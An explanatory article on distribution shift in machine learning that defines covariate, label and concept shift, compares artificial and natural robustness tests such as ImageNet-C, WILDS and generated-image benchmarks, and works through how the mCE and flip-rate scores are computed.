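# Artificial and natural distribution shift: how robustness tests define, build and score them

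## What a distribution shift is, and the two ways to get one

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later tested or used on. A distribution is the pattern, never fully known, that makes some inputs and answers more common than others. Chest X-rays from one hospital, for example, follow a slightly different pattern from those at another. Models tend to lose accuracy when the pattern changes, so researchers build tests that change it on purpose. Some researchers alter existing inputs, for instance by blurring photographs, while others collect new, unaltered inputs from another place, time, device or group of people.

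The usual way of evaluating a model avoids any such change. A developer randomly splits one pool of data, trains the model on the larger part and tests it on the rest. Because both parts come from the same pool, statisticians treat every example as an independent draw from one distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption, for independent and identically distributed). A good score then shows that the model has done more than memorize its training examples, but not that it will do well on data someone else collected.

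In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It scored 0.931 on new patients from the same two systems and 0.815 on patients from a third system, in Indiana. The Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the second figure is rough, but the drop was statistically significant.

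Much of the 0.931 probably reflected which hospital an X-ray came from rather than signs of disease in the lungs. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled test set. A network could easily have learned to do this, since one that Zech and colleagues trained to name the hospital from the image was right more than 99.9% of the time for both systems. They then drew groups of patients that differed only in their pneumonia rates. When the rates at the two training sites were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those sites. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score at the training sites rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. Networks trained at just one of the two systems did worse at the other, but not significantly worse in Indiana.

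Newer models still show such drops. The 2026 paper *NeuroPlast* describes a chest X-ray model that was right on 97.9% of images from its own source, a group of children in Guangzhou, and on 79.5% of images from a database compiled in Qatar and Bangladesh. It still detected 99.4% of the pneumonia cases in that database, and almost all its errors were healthy lungs that it labelled as sick. A skin cancer model in the same paper made the more dangerous error of missing disease. It detected 45.2% of melanomas in data from Vienna, the source of its training data, and 18.6% in data from Barcelona.

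### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write $x$ for an input, such as an X-ray, and $y$ for its correct label, such as "pneumonia". A distribution $P(x,y)$ gives the probability of each pair, and a distribution shift is any case in which

$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x,y).$$

Data drawn from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data drawn from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). The joint probability can be factored as $P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$ or as $P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) use these factors to sort shifts into three types.

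In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, $P(y\mid x)$, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a car is still "car".

In label shift, the label frequencies $P(y)$ change, but the distribution of inputs for each label, $P(x\mid y)$, stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of a disease outbreak, in which more people are ill but the illness produces the same symptoms.

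In concept shift, $P(y\mid x)$ itself changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. Yang and colleagues use the example of asking which team Lionel Messi plays for. A model trained before 2023 may answer Paris Saint-Germain, but the right answer has since become Inter Miami.

The types of shift overlap. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of ill people and 5% of healthy ones. If 1% of the population is ill, about 15% of people with the symptom have the disease. If an outbreak raises the share of ill people to 10%, about 67% do. This label shift has changed $P(y\mid x)$, so a classifier fitted before the outbreak will now give probabilities that are far too low. By its definition, concept shift would therefore include most label shifts too. It is more useful to look at what stays fixed, and *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) offers a causal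 rule of thumb for this. Label shift is the natural assumption when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift is when the input causes the label.

A shift can be both a covariate shift and a label shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a label that the input fully determines, so $P(y\mid x)$ cannot change even if the label frequencies do. More often, a shift fits neither definition exactly. Critics have long objected to treating real shifts as purely one or the other, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) develops a model in which a covariate shift and a label shift follow one another. The pneumonia data look like such a mixture, since the hospitals differed both in how common the disease was and in how their X-rays looked.

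### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

Most of the well-known robustness tests for image models start from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. By August 2014 it held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Its yearly competition used 1,000 of the categories, including computer mice and Saharan horned vipers. The organizers took the photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and each photograph has a single label.

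The competition's 2012 edition has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organizers withheld. Researchers therefore often use the validation set as their test set, as *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) did for most of its experiments. The standard score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice matches the label. Top-1 error is the share it gets wrong. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the label is among the model's five best guesses.

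Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) write in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most widely reported number in visual recognition. They relabelled the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images deserved more than one label, and 3.8% of the images contained nothing from the 1,000 categories. Correcting the labels helped some models far more than others. EVA-02, an image classifier trained with supervision, went from 91.33% to 91.38%, while OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 went from 72.54% to 77.64%. A plausible reading is that EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns as well as its objects. Both would raise its score on a test set from the same source, so high in-distribution accuracy partly measures how well a model fits one dataset.

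### Altering the inputs or changing their source

An artificial shift takes each test example and applies a known operation $c$ to the input while keeping the label:

$$(x,\,y)\;\longmapsto\;(c(x),\,y).$$

The operation might add noise, blur the picture or paint fog over it. Many papers say "synthetic" instead of "artificial". *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses "synthetic" for any shift made by modifying existing images specifically to test robustness. The best-known example is ImageNet-C, a damaged copy of the ImageNet validation set. An artificial shift is meant to be a covariate shift, in which the pictures change but the right answers stay the same. That holds only while $c$ leaves enough of the picture for the label to remain true. If the fog hides the dog completely, we learn nothing about the model from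 a wrong answer.

A natural shift leaves every input as it was and changes where the inputs come from. For Taori and colleagues, this means a dataset that relies only on unmodified images. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten such datasets, describe the change with the idea of a domain, a group of data points that share a source, such as one hospital, one camera or one country. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$, and the training and test data mix the same list of domains in different proportions:

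$$P_{\text{train}}=\sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}}\,P_d,\qquad P_{\text{test}}=\sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}}\,P_d .$$

The weight $q_d$ is the share of the data that comes from domain $d$, and the weights add up to one. If every test domain also occurs in training and only the shares differ, Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift. If the test domains have weight zero in training, the setting is domain generalization.

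Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of the images from domain A and 70% of those from domain B. Its overall accuracy is 92.5% when A supplies 90% of the data, but 72.5% when B does. Under subpopulation shift, a developer can find this weakness in advance by scoring each domain separately. Under domain generalization, the training data contain no images from B, so testing on a held-out part of those data cannot reveal this weakness. For example, in one WILDS dataset, the model has to decide whether small patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals contain tumor. Koh and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from a hospital absent from training.

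The mixture formula allows artificial data, since a folder of blurred pictures could serve as a domain. The shift is natural when each $P_d$ describes data that somebody collected and left unaltered. Researchers routinely distinguish between synthetic and natural shifts. For example, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) classifies ImageNet-C as a synthetic shift and a newly collected ImageNet test set as a natural one. Some datasets, such as sketches of objects, are harder to classify.

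Each kind of shift has an advantage the other lacks. The developers of the vision model that has to work at night could darken their daytime photographs with a few lines of code. This takes little effort, is exactly specified, and gives anyone who repeats it the same test. Each darkened photograph also has an original to compare it with, so if the model gets the original right and the darkened version wrong, the darkening caused the error. But the darkened photographs still show daytime traffic, without headlights or glare on wet asphalt. Photographs taken at night include these features of real night driving, but they differ from the daytime set in so many ways that the developers can't tell from a drop in accuracy which difference caused it.

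Medical data can differ in many ways at once. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 measurements, such as blood pressure and respiratory rate, across three collections of intensive-care records. Between any two collections, 18 to 29 measurements differed clearly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum. In pathology, where models read microscope images of tissue, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists differences between medical centers in staining, scanner, surgical technique and laboratory protocol.

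*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten models and found that all of them strongly encode which center an image came from. When a classifier built on one of these models misclassified a cancer type, it was typically because the image resembled images of the other type from the same center. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later evaluation of 20 models, none fully robust, in which performance still dropped between centers after the stain colors were standardized and the models' internal representations were corrected. An artificial test that varied only the stain would have missed part of the problem.

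Researchers can sometimes isolate one factor within natural data. Zech and colleagues equalized the pneumonia rates of their two hospitals by choosing which patients to include, without altering any X-rays. This method requires large datasets and a record of the factor, and often one or the other is missing.

### Average case and worst case

Artificial shifts come in two versions that the single word "robustness" tends to blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, who made ImageNet-C, separate them with a pair of formulas. Let $f$ be a classifier and $D$ the distribution it trained on. Its ordinary accuracy is $P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)=y\big)$. Now let $C$ be a set of corruptions, each with a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the real world. Corruption robustness is the accuracy that remains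 on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial robustness is the accuracy that remains when an opponent picks the most damaging small change $\delta$, whose size $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ must stay below a budget $b$:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p<b}\;P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

In the first formula, $c$ does not depend on the classifier, so every model is tested on the same corruptions, such as fog. The second formula chooses $\delta$ for the classifier under test, so the altered images differ from model to model. As printed, it also applies one $\delta$ to all images, because the minimum is outside the probability. Attackers usually compute a new $\delta$ for each image, and the quantity to report is then the share of images that the classifier gets right under every permitted $\delta$.

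The average depends on the choice of $C$ and its probabilities. A model that is right on 90% of foggy images and 50% of noisy ones scores 70% if the two corruptions count equally, and 86% if fog is nine times as common as noise. The worst case doesn't depend on these probabilities, but it does depend on the budget $b$ and on how one measures size. Which of the two a developer should measure depends on the problems they expect. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that speech recognition researchers have concentrated on street noise, background chatter and wind because these are everywhere and still cause errors. The worst case matters more when someone has a reason to attack the system.

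## Deciding whether a test is artificial or natural

Testing a model on blurred photographs is clearly artificial, while testing it on X-rays from a new hospital is natural. Many well-known tests are harder to classify. For example, researchers have pasted photographed birds onto new backgrounds, had people photograph objects from prescribed angles, and trained models on cartoons to test them on photographs. The literature contains three criteria for classifying such tests, and the same test can be natural by one criterion and artificial by another.

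### Three criteria

Taori and colleagues call a test artificial if someone modified the images and natural otherwise. This is easy to check because it depends only on how researchers made the dataset.

Koh and colleagues ask whether the shift is likely to arise when people use the model. They judge the data, the task and the split into training and test sets separately, because any one of them can be unrealistic. As an example of an unrealistic split, they describe a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime photographs and tested only on nighttime ones. The photographs are genuine, but any reasonable training set for a detector in real use would include both kinds. These judgments depend on the application and often need an expert. For instance, images from state-of-the-art equipment are realistic data for a well-equipped hospital but not necessarily for a clinic with older machines.

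Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, object that existing tests change time, camera, location and other factors all at once, in unspecified ways. Several of their own tests change one recorded factor at a time. In StreetView StoreFronts, a model has to name the type of business in a Google StreetView picture. The 200,000 training images were taken in 2019 in the United States, Canada and Mexico with a newer camera system. Each of four test sets changes one of these attributes. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, misclassified 27.2% of in-distribution images, between 27.7% and 28.6% of those from an earlier year or an older camera, and 56.7% of those from France. Changing the country therefore raised the error rate far more than changing the year or camera, although a change of country involves several differences at once, since French shopfronts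 have their own architecture and design.

Changing one factor at a time makes any test easier to interpret, whether or not someone altered the images. It is therefore more a reason to care less about the label "natural" than a way to define it. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the division is fundamental. They collected 1,000 photographs from Flickr that were already blurry, and report that the methods that help against artificial corruptions also help on these.

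### Hard cases

The table applies the three criteria to tests that are hard to classify. An asterisk marks a verdict that follows from a criterion but that its authors did not state.

| Test | What it contains | Unmodified images? | Shift likely in use? | One factor at a time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Handwritten digits in changed colors | No* | Not generally | Yes* |
| Waterbirds, Backgrounds Challenge | Photographed objects on replaced backgrounds | No* | Not generally | Yes* |
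| PACS | Cartoons and other stylized images for training, photographs for testing | Yes* | Not generally | No* |
| BREEDS | Some subclasses of a category (such as dog breeds) for training, others for testing | Yes* | Not necessarily | Yes* |
| ObjectNet | Photographs of posed objects | Yes | Not necessarily | No* |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other renditions of objects | Yes | Doubtful | No* |
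| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | Yes | No* | No |
| Simulated images | Scenes rendered by a computer | Unclear* | Sometimes | Possible* |
| Generated images | Pictures made by an image generator | Unclear* | Depends on the generator* | Nearly* |

Taori and colleagues classify ObjectNet as natural because its photographs are unaltered. Koh and colleagues group it with contrived splits because its photographers used a few prescribed viewpoints. Those viewpoints are useful for studying camera angles, but people don't normally take pictures that way. Taori and colleagues also count ImageNet-A as natural, though in a category of its own. The separate category seems wise because ImageNet-A contains only pictures that an older model got wrong, and no user sends a system only pictures like that.

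ImageNet-R is "doubtful" because Koh and colleagues don't judge it individually. They list it among tests that combine different datasets, and consider many of those tests more drastic than anything likely in practice. But ImageNet-R's drawings and toys would be everyday inputs for a search engine that indexes the whole web.

Even tests with altered images can be classed as natural. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) defines natural corruptions as shifts that arise in real applications, and its survey of natural tests includes background changes. Backgrounds do change in real life, but the changes in Waterbirds and the Backgrounds Challenge were made by cutting out the object and replacing the background.

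Opinions also differ on whether BREEDS is realistic. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* describes it as a simulation of realistic deployment, but Koh and colleagues doubt this. Both views have some merit. A deployed dog classifier will eventually be given a breed that was not in its training data, but usually among many that were, whereas every breed in the BREEDS test is new.

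### Real images in an unrealistic split

PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. In the version that Koh and colleagues describe, a model trains only on the cartoons and other stylized images and is tested on the photographs. The images are unaltered, so the test is natural by Taori and colleagues' criterion. But Koh and colleagues group it with Colored MNIST, as a useful testbed whose shift does not generally resemble the shifts models face in real use. A developer who needs to classify photographs of everyday objects is unlikely to have only drawings to train on.

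The test is unrealistic because of which images go into training, not because of the images themselves. If we swap the training and test sets, the same images make a much more plausible test, because a model trained on photographs will encounter cartoons when someone uses it on web pages.

Splitting up existing data can also produce a realistic test. Koh and colleagues built WILDS by adapting existing datasets. In one of its satellite-image tests, a model trains on pictures taken before a certain year and is tested on later ones, which any real system would also face. The shift in a test that uses unmodified images can therefore be realistic or unrealistic.

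Researchers also re-split existing data to control the shift. *ControlledShifts* (2026) does this for models that predict how road users will move. One function describes each recorded traffic scenario by some property, and another assigns the scenario to a "seen" set for training or an "unseen" set for testing. Both sets come from the same recordings, so their format and quality stay fixed, and the paper concludes that the induced shift is the only variation. That is probably too strong, because a split that keeps dense traffic out of training, for example, will also remove much of city driving. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) makes a similar point about pictures of people. Researchers can select older women and younger men, but they can't ensure that skin tone and other attributes remain uniform. Fully synthetic datasets avoid this problem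 but are less realistic.

### Test images from simulators and image generators

The criterion of Taori and colleagues does not classify images generated entirely by computer, because they are neither unmodified photographs nor altered ones. A simulated dataset can still meet the realism criterion that PACS fails. Koh and colleagues accept that training on simulated data and then moving to real data is realistic where real data are much harder to get, although they leave such cases out of WILDS.

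Simulators give precise control over test images but have practical limits. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, note that snow and other weather is very hard to render, and that a simulator needs 3D models of every class of object. They judge each source of test images by whether it is realistic, easy to scale up and adjustable in strength. In their comparison, photographs collected by people are realistic but not scalable or adjustable, simple corruptions are scalable and adjustable but not realistic, and image generators could be all three.

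Most of these generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture that fits a text description. *ImageNet-D* (2024) used one, Stable Diffusion, to produce objects on varied backgrounds without cutting and pasting. Dünkel and colleagues added control over strength. For each pair of object class and shift, such as heavy snow, they trained a small set of extra parameters, $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$, and added it to the generator's own parameters $\theta$:

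$$\theta^{*}=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}.$$

Raising the scale $s$ from zero gradually adds snow to an otherwise similar picture. The test set has 192,168 images, covering 14 shifts in weather and artistic style at five severity levels. A filter removes pictures that no longer show the intended object, and in a user study about 1% of the remaining images had this fault.

To check the result against real photographs, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a dataset with labelled weather conditions. The model's accuracy on their generated weather stayed at about 95% up to $s=1.5$ and began to fall at 2.0, but was still higher than on the real bad-weather photographs. They suspect that the real photographs also differ in quality, size and noise, so that weather explains only part of the lower accuracy on them.

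Generated pictures may also be too easy. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on pictures from the generator Flux-dev correctly classified 95.5% of new pictures from Flux-dev but only 19.3% of real ones. The paper takes such gaps as a strong hint that generated classes are easier to tell apart. By contrast, *What's in Common?* (2025), which tests whether models can find what several scenes share, found generated images generally harder than real ones. The generated images included unusual features such as green marble backgrounds and a rubber duck the size of a remote control.

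The generator adds a shift of its own to the one the researchers intended. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), a classifier could tell generated from real ImageNet pictures with very high confidence, although errors on each kind of picture somewhat predicted errors on the other. Dünkel and colleagues partly correct for this by using generated pictures for the baseline as well. They subtract the error at $s=0$ from the error at each higher scale, so a model isn't penalized merely for doing worse on generated pictures. The subtraction doesn't remove every side effect of adding snow, and they acknowledge that they can't always attribute a failure to the intended shift alone.

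In medicine, a generator can produce images that archives are unlikely to contain, such as the same X-ray as a different scanner would have taken it. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained a model to encode a chest X-ray, replace the recorded scanner type and redraw the image with the anatomy largely intact. They then trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, each on images from one of two scanner types. For each classifier, they compared the change in score on redrawn images with the change on real images from the other scanner type. The correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, the best of the simple alterations.

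The correlation of 0.93 probably overstates how well the method works. It combines results from one direction of shift, where scores fell, and another, where they rose, so a method could correlate well by predicting only whether scores would rise or fall. Kendall's $\tau$, a correlation that uses only the order of the results, was 0.49, compared with 0.13 for sharpening. On mammograms the ordinary correlation was 0.69, and tests on the generated images underestimated the drop in scores. The generator also had to learn from images taken with the target scanners, so a hospital would still need such images, though not their diagnoses.

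In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw each patient's chest X-ray for two sexes and eight ages. They counted how often a classifier for fluid around the lungs changed its decision. When they moved an ordinary classifier from one dataset to another, its decision changed for 14.3% of the redrawn images. Each change could mean that the classifier relies on age or sex, or that the generator altered more than it should have. They therefore recommend checking the generator and using the method to supplement tests on outside data.

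### What to ask of a test that someone calls natural

Recent papers have added other classifications, and they don't all use "natural" in the same sense. *ALSA* (2025), on estimating a model's accuracy under shift, sorts datasets into natural, synthetic, subpopulation, domain and temporal shifts. These groups overlap, since photographs taken ten years later than the training data are both a temporal and a natural shift. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo and colleagues, 2026) covers systems that learn by acting in an environment. It classifies shifts by which component changes, when it changes and what effects an observer sees, rather than by origin.

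In *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness under the EU's AI Act, natural robustness covers perturbations that occur spontaneously in use, including noise, as opposed to deliberate attacks. By that usage, a developer could present a good score on ImageNet-C as evidence of natural robustness. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, even lists LAION-C, a set of artificially distorted images, under "natural corruption". A reader who meets the word in a robustness claim should therefore ask several more specific questions:

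- Did anyone alter, render or generate the inputs?
- Is there a shift at all for this model? *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* uses the standard test set of CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures, as a "natural shift", although that set normally serves as the in-distribution test. Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a shift for models trained on Instagram images, which may well include art.
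- Who would have the training data and then meet the test data? If nobody would, the test may still be useful for research, but it is poor evidence about a product.
- What else changed along with the factor in the test's name?
- How did the researchers choose the examples? If they kept those that one model got wrong, the difficulty of the test partly reflects that model's weaknesses.
- Do the task and the score fit the intended use? Koh and colleagues give the example of automatic wildlife cameras. Conservationists may want to know how many individual animals of each species there are, and may care most about the rare ones. Average accuracy at naming the species in each photograph is only loosely related to that.

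## Building a test by corrupting images

Most tests of this kind follow the pattern of ImageNet-C. To build it, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, each at five severity levels, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This produced 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images, all with their original labels.

### The design of ImageNet-C

The 15 types fall into four groups. Each group has one extra type that researchers can use while developing a model.

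| Group | Test corruptions | Validation corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the corruption types imitate effects seen in real photographs. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, bit errors can cause impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values), and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly toward an object. Brightness belongs to the weather group because it varies with daylight.

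The test uses five levels because the same type of damage can range from negligible to severe. Within a level, the program also varies the damage at random where possible. For example, each foggy image has its own fog, so a model cannot do well by learning to ignore one fixed pattern.

Researchers can use the validation corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) to develop a method without using the test corruptions. If a researcher tries ten versions of a training method and keeps the one with the best ImageNet-C score, part of that score will reflect the selection. Choosing the version by its score on the validation corruptions avoids this, at least in principle.

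Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training on ImageNet, any other dataset, and altered images such as crops, mirror images or pictures with uniform noise. They discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, and ask anyone who does so to disclose it. They want to measure how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on, as people can handle a new Instagram filter. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough to make it handle other blurs.

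### How four of the corruptions work

The yamle software library contains an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, with the settings for each severity level. The table lists the settings for large images.

| Corruption | Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation $\sigma$ | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Motion blur | Radius and spread, in pixels | 10, 3 | 15, 5 | 15, 8 | 15, 12 | 20, 15 |
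| Fog | Amount $a$ | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| JPEG compression | Quality | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |

For Gaussian noise, the program rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1, adds an independent random number to each color value of each pixel, and cuts off anything outside the range:

$$x'=\text{clip}(x+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

At level 5, the typical disturbance is therefore more than a third of the distance from black to white.

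Motion blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels along a short line through it. The program picks a random angle for the line, between −45 and 45 degrees, and uses it for the whole picture. yamle's developers rewrote this function to avoid depending on another library, so its blurred pictures will not exactly match those from the original function.

Fog begins with a random cloud pattern $F$, whose values lie between 0 and 1. To draw it, the program starts from a coarse grid and repeatedly fills in the points between, giving each the average of its neighbors plus a random nudge. The nudges shrink at every finer scale. A second setting, the decay, falls from 2 at level 1 to 1.4 at level 5, which makes them shrink more slowly and gives patchier fog. If $m$ is the highest value in the picture, the foggy picture is

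$$x'=(x+aF)\,\frac{m}{m+a}.$$

With $m=1$ and $a=3$, this becomes $x'=\tfrac14x+\tfrac34F$, so the original image contributes 25% of the result at level 5, compared with 40% at level 1.

JPEG compression is the simplest of the four. The program saves the picture as a JPEG file at a low quality setting, which discards fine detail, then reopens it.

The settings also depend on image size. For images up to 32 pixels wide, such as CIFAR-10's, yamle raises the noise from 0.04 at level 1 to 0.10 at level 5. The most severe noise on small images is weaker than level 2 on large ones, so a claim that a model withstands "severity 5" must include the dataset's name.

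### From error rates to mCE

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the top-1 error of a model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. A plain average of these errors would mix types of very different difficulty. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, averages 92.3% error on impulse noise but 56.5% on brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption to get the corruption error, or CE:

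$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

A model can have a low mCE just because it makes few errors on any images, damaged or not. To measure the damage itself, they subtract each model's error on clean images:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

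The average over the 15 types is the relative mCE. The example below uses error rates, in percent, for one corruption. All of them are invented except AlexNet's clean error of 43.5. The invented model has a clean error of 24.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error | 30 | 35 | 42 | 50 | 58 | 215 |
| AlexNet's error | 55 | 62 | 70 | 78 | 85 | 350 |
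| Model's error minus 24 | 6 | 11 | 18 | 26 | 34 | 95 |
| AlexNet's error minus 43.5 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 26.5 | 34.5 | 41.5 | 132.5 |

The corruption error is $215/350=61.4\%$, and the relative corruption error is $95/132.5=71.7\%$. The model makes about 61% as many errors as AlexNet on the corrupted images, but its accuracy drops about 72% as much as AlexNet's.

Code for relative CE should subtract the clean error at every level. The formula in the original paper lacks the inner brackets, so it could also mean a single subtraction, but the published scores rule that out. ResNet-50's relative CE on Gaussian noise is 104%, which fits subtraction at every level. A single subtraction would give about 83%.

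Hendrycks and Dietterich report these figures for networks trained without the test corruptions:

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | Relative mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter, but relative mCE did not improve. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that better accuracy explains most of the progress on corrupted images, and that robustness in itself barely changed. The ResNeXt networks, which modify the ResNet design, improved on both scores.

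The conclusion about AlexNet and ResNet depends on measuring losses in percentage points, and AlexNet has less accuracy to lose. On impulse noise, AlexNet falls from 56.5% accuracy to 7.7%, a loss of about 49 points. ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to roughly 23%, a loss of about 53 points, so its relative CE is above 100%. But ResNet-50 keeps 31% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet only 14%, and by that measure ResNet-50 is clearly more robust. A model that guesses at random has a relative mCE of zero because corruption cannot make it worse, so relative mCE is only meaningful alongside the clean error.

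### The choice of reference model

Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions unequal weights. One percentage point of error changes the CE by 1.8 points for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose model P has 30% error on brightness and 70% on Gaussian noise, and model Q has 36% and 62%. Q has the lower plain average, 49% against 50%. Dividing by AlexNet's actual errors of 56.5% and 88.6% gives average scores of 66.1% for P and 66.8% for Q, so P ranks first.

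Hendrycks and Dietterich accept any reference model, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, in which case mCE becomes a plain average error. Recent papers often choose the plain average. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) recommends averaging accuracy over all the corruption sets as the straightforward method. A plain average doesn't depend on a network from 2012, but the hardest corruptions contribute most of the errors. Neither weighting reflects how often each type of damage occurs in use. Developers should weight by those frequencies if they know them, and otherwise publish the score for each corruption.

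The choice of baseline also affects how much a new method appears to improve the score. On their project page, Hendrycks and Dietterich list a training method called Patch Uniform with an mCE of 74.3%, 2.4 points below the 76.7% of a standard ResNet-50. The group that developed Patch Uniform had a standard ResNet-50 with an mCE of 80.6%, so the method improved on that model by 6.3 points. Training details alone can evidently move the score by several points, so a fair comparison needs both models to come from the same training setup.

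### Small changes over time: ImageNet-P

A model can also be unreliable because its answer changes when the image has hardly changed. To measure this, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-P (P for perturbation). They turned each validation image into sequences of more than 30 frames, using 10 kinds of small change. In a translation sequence, for instance, the image moves sideways one pixel at a time.

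For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the model's first choice changes:

$$\text{FP}=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf 1\!\left[f\big(x^{(i)}_j\big)\neq f\big(x^{(i)}_{j-1}\big)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the two predictions differ and 0 when they agree. In noise sequences, each frame adds new noise to the original image, so the test compares the prediction for each noisy frame with the prediction for the clean first frame. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the model's flip rate, and averaging this rate over the 10 kinds of change gives the mean flip rate.

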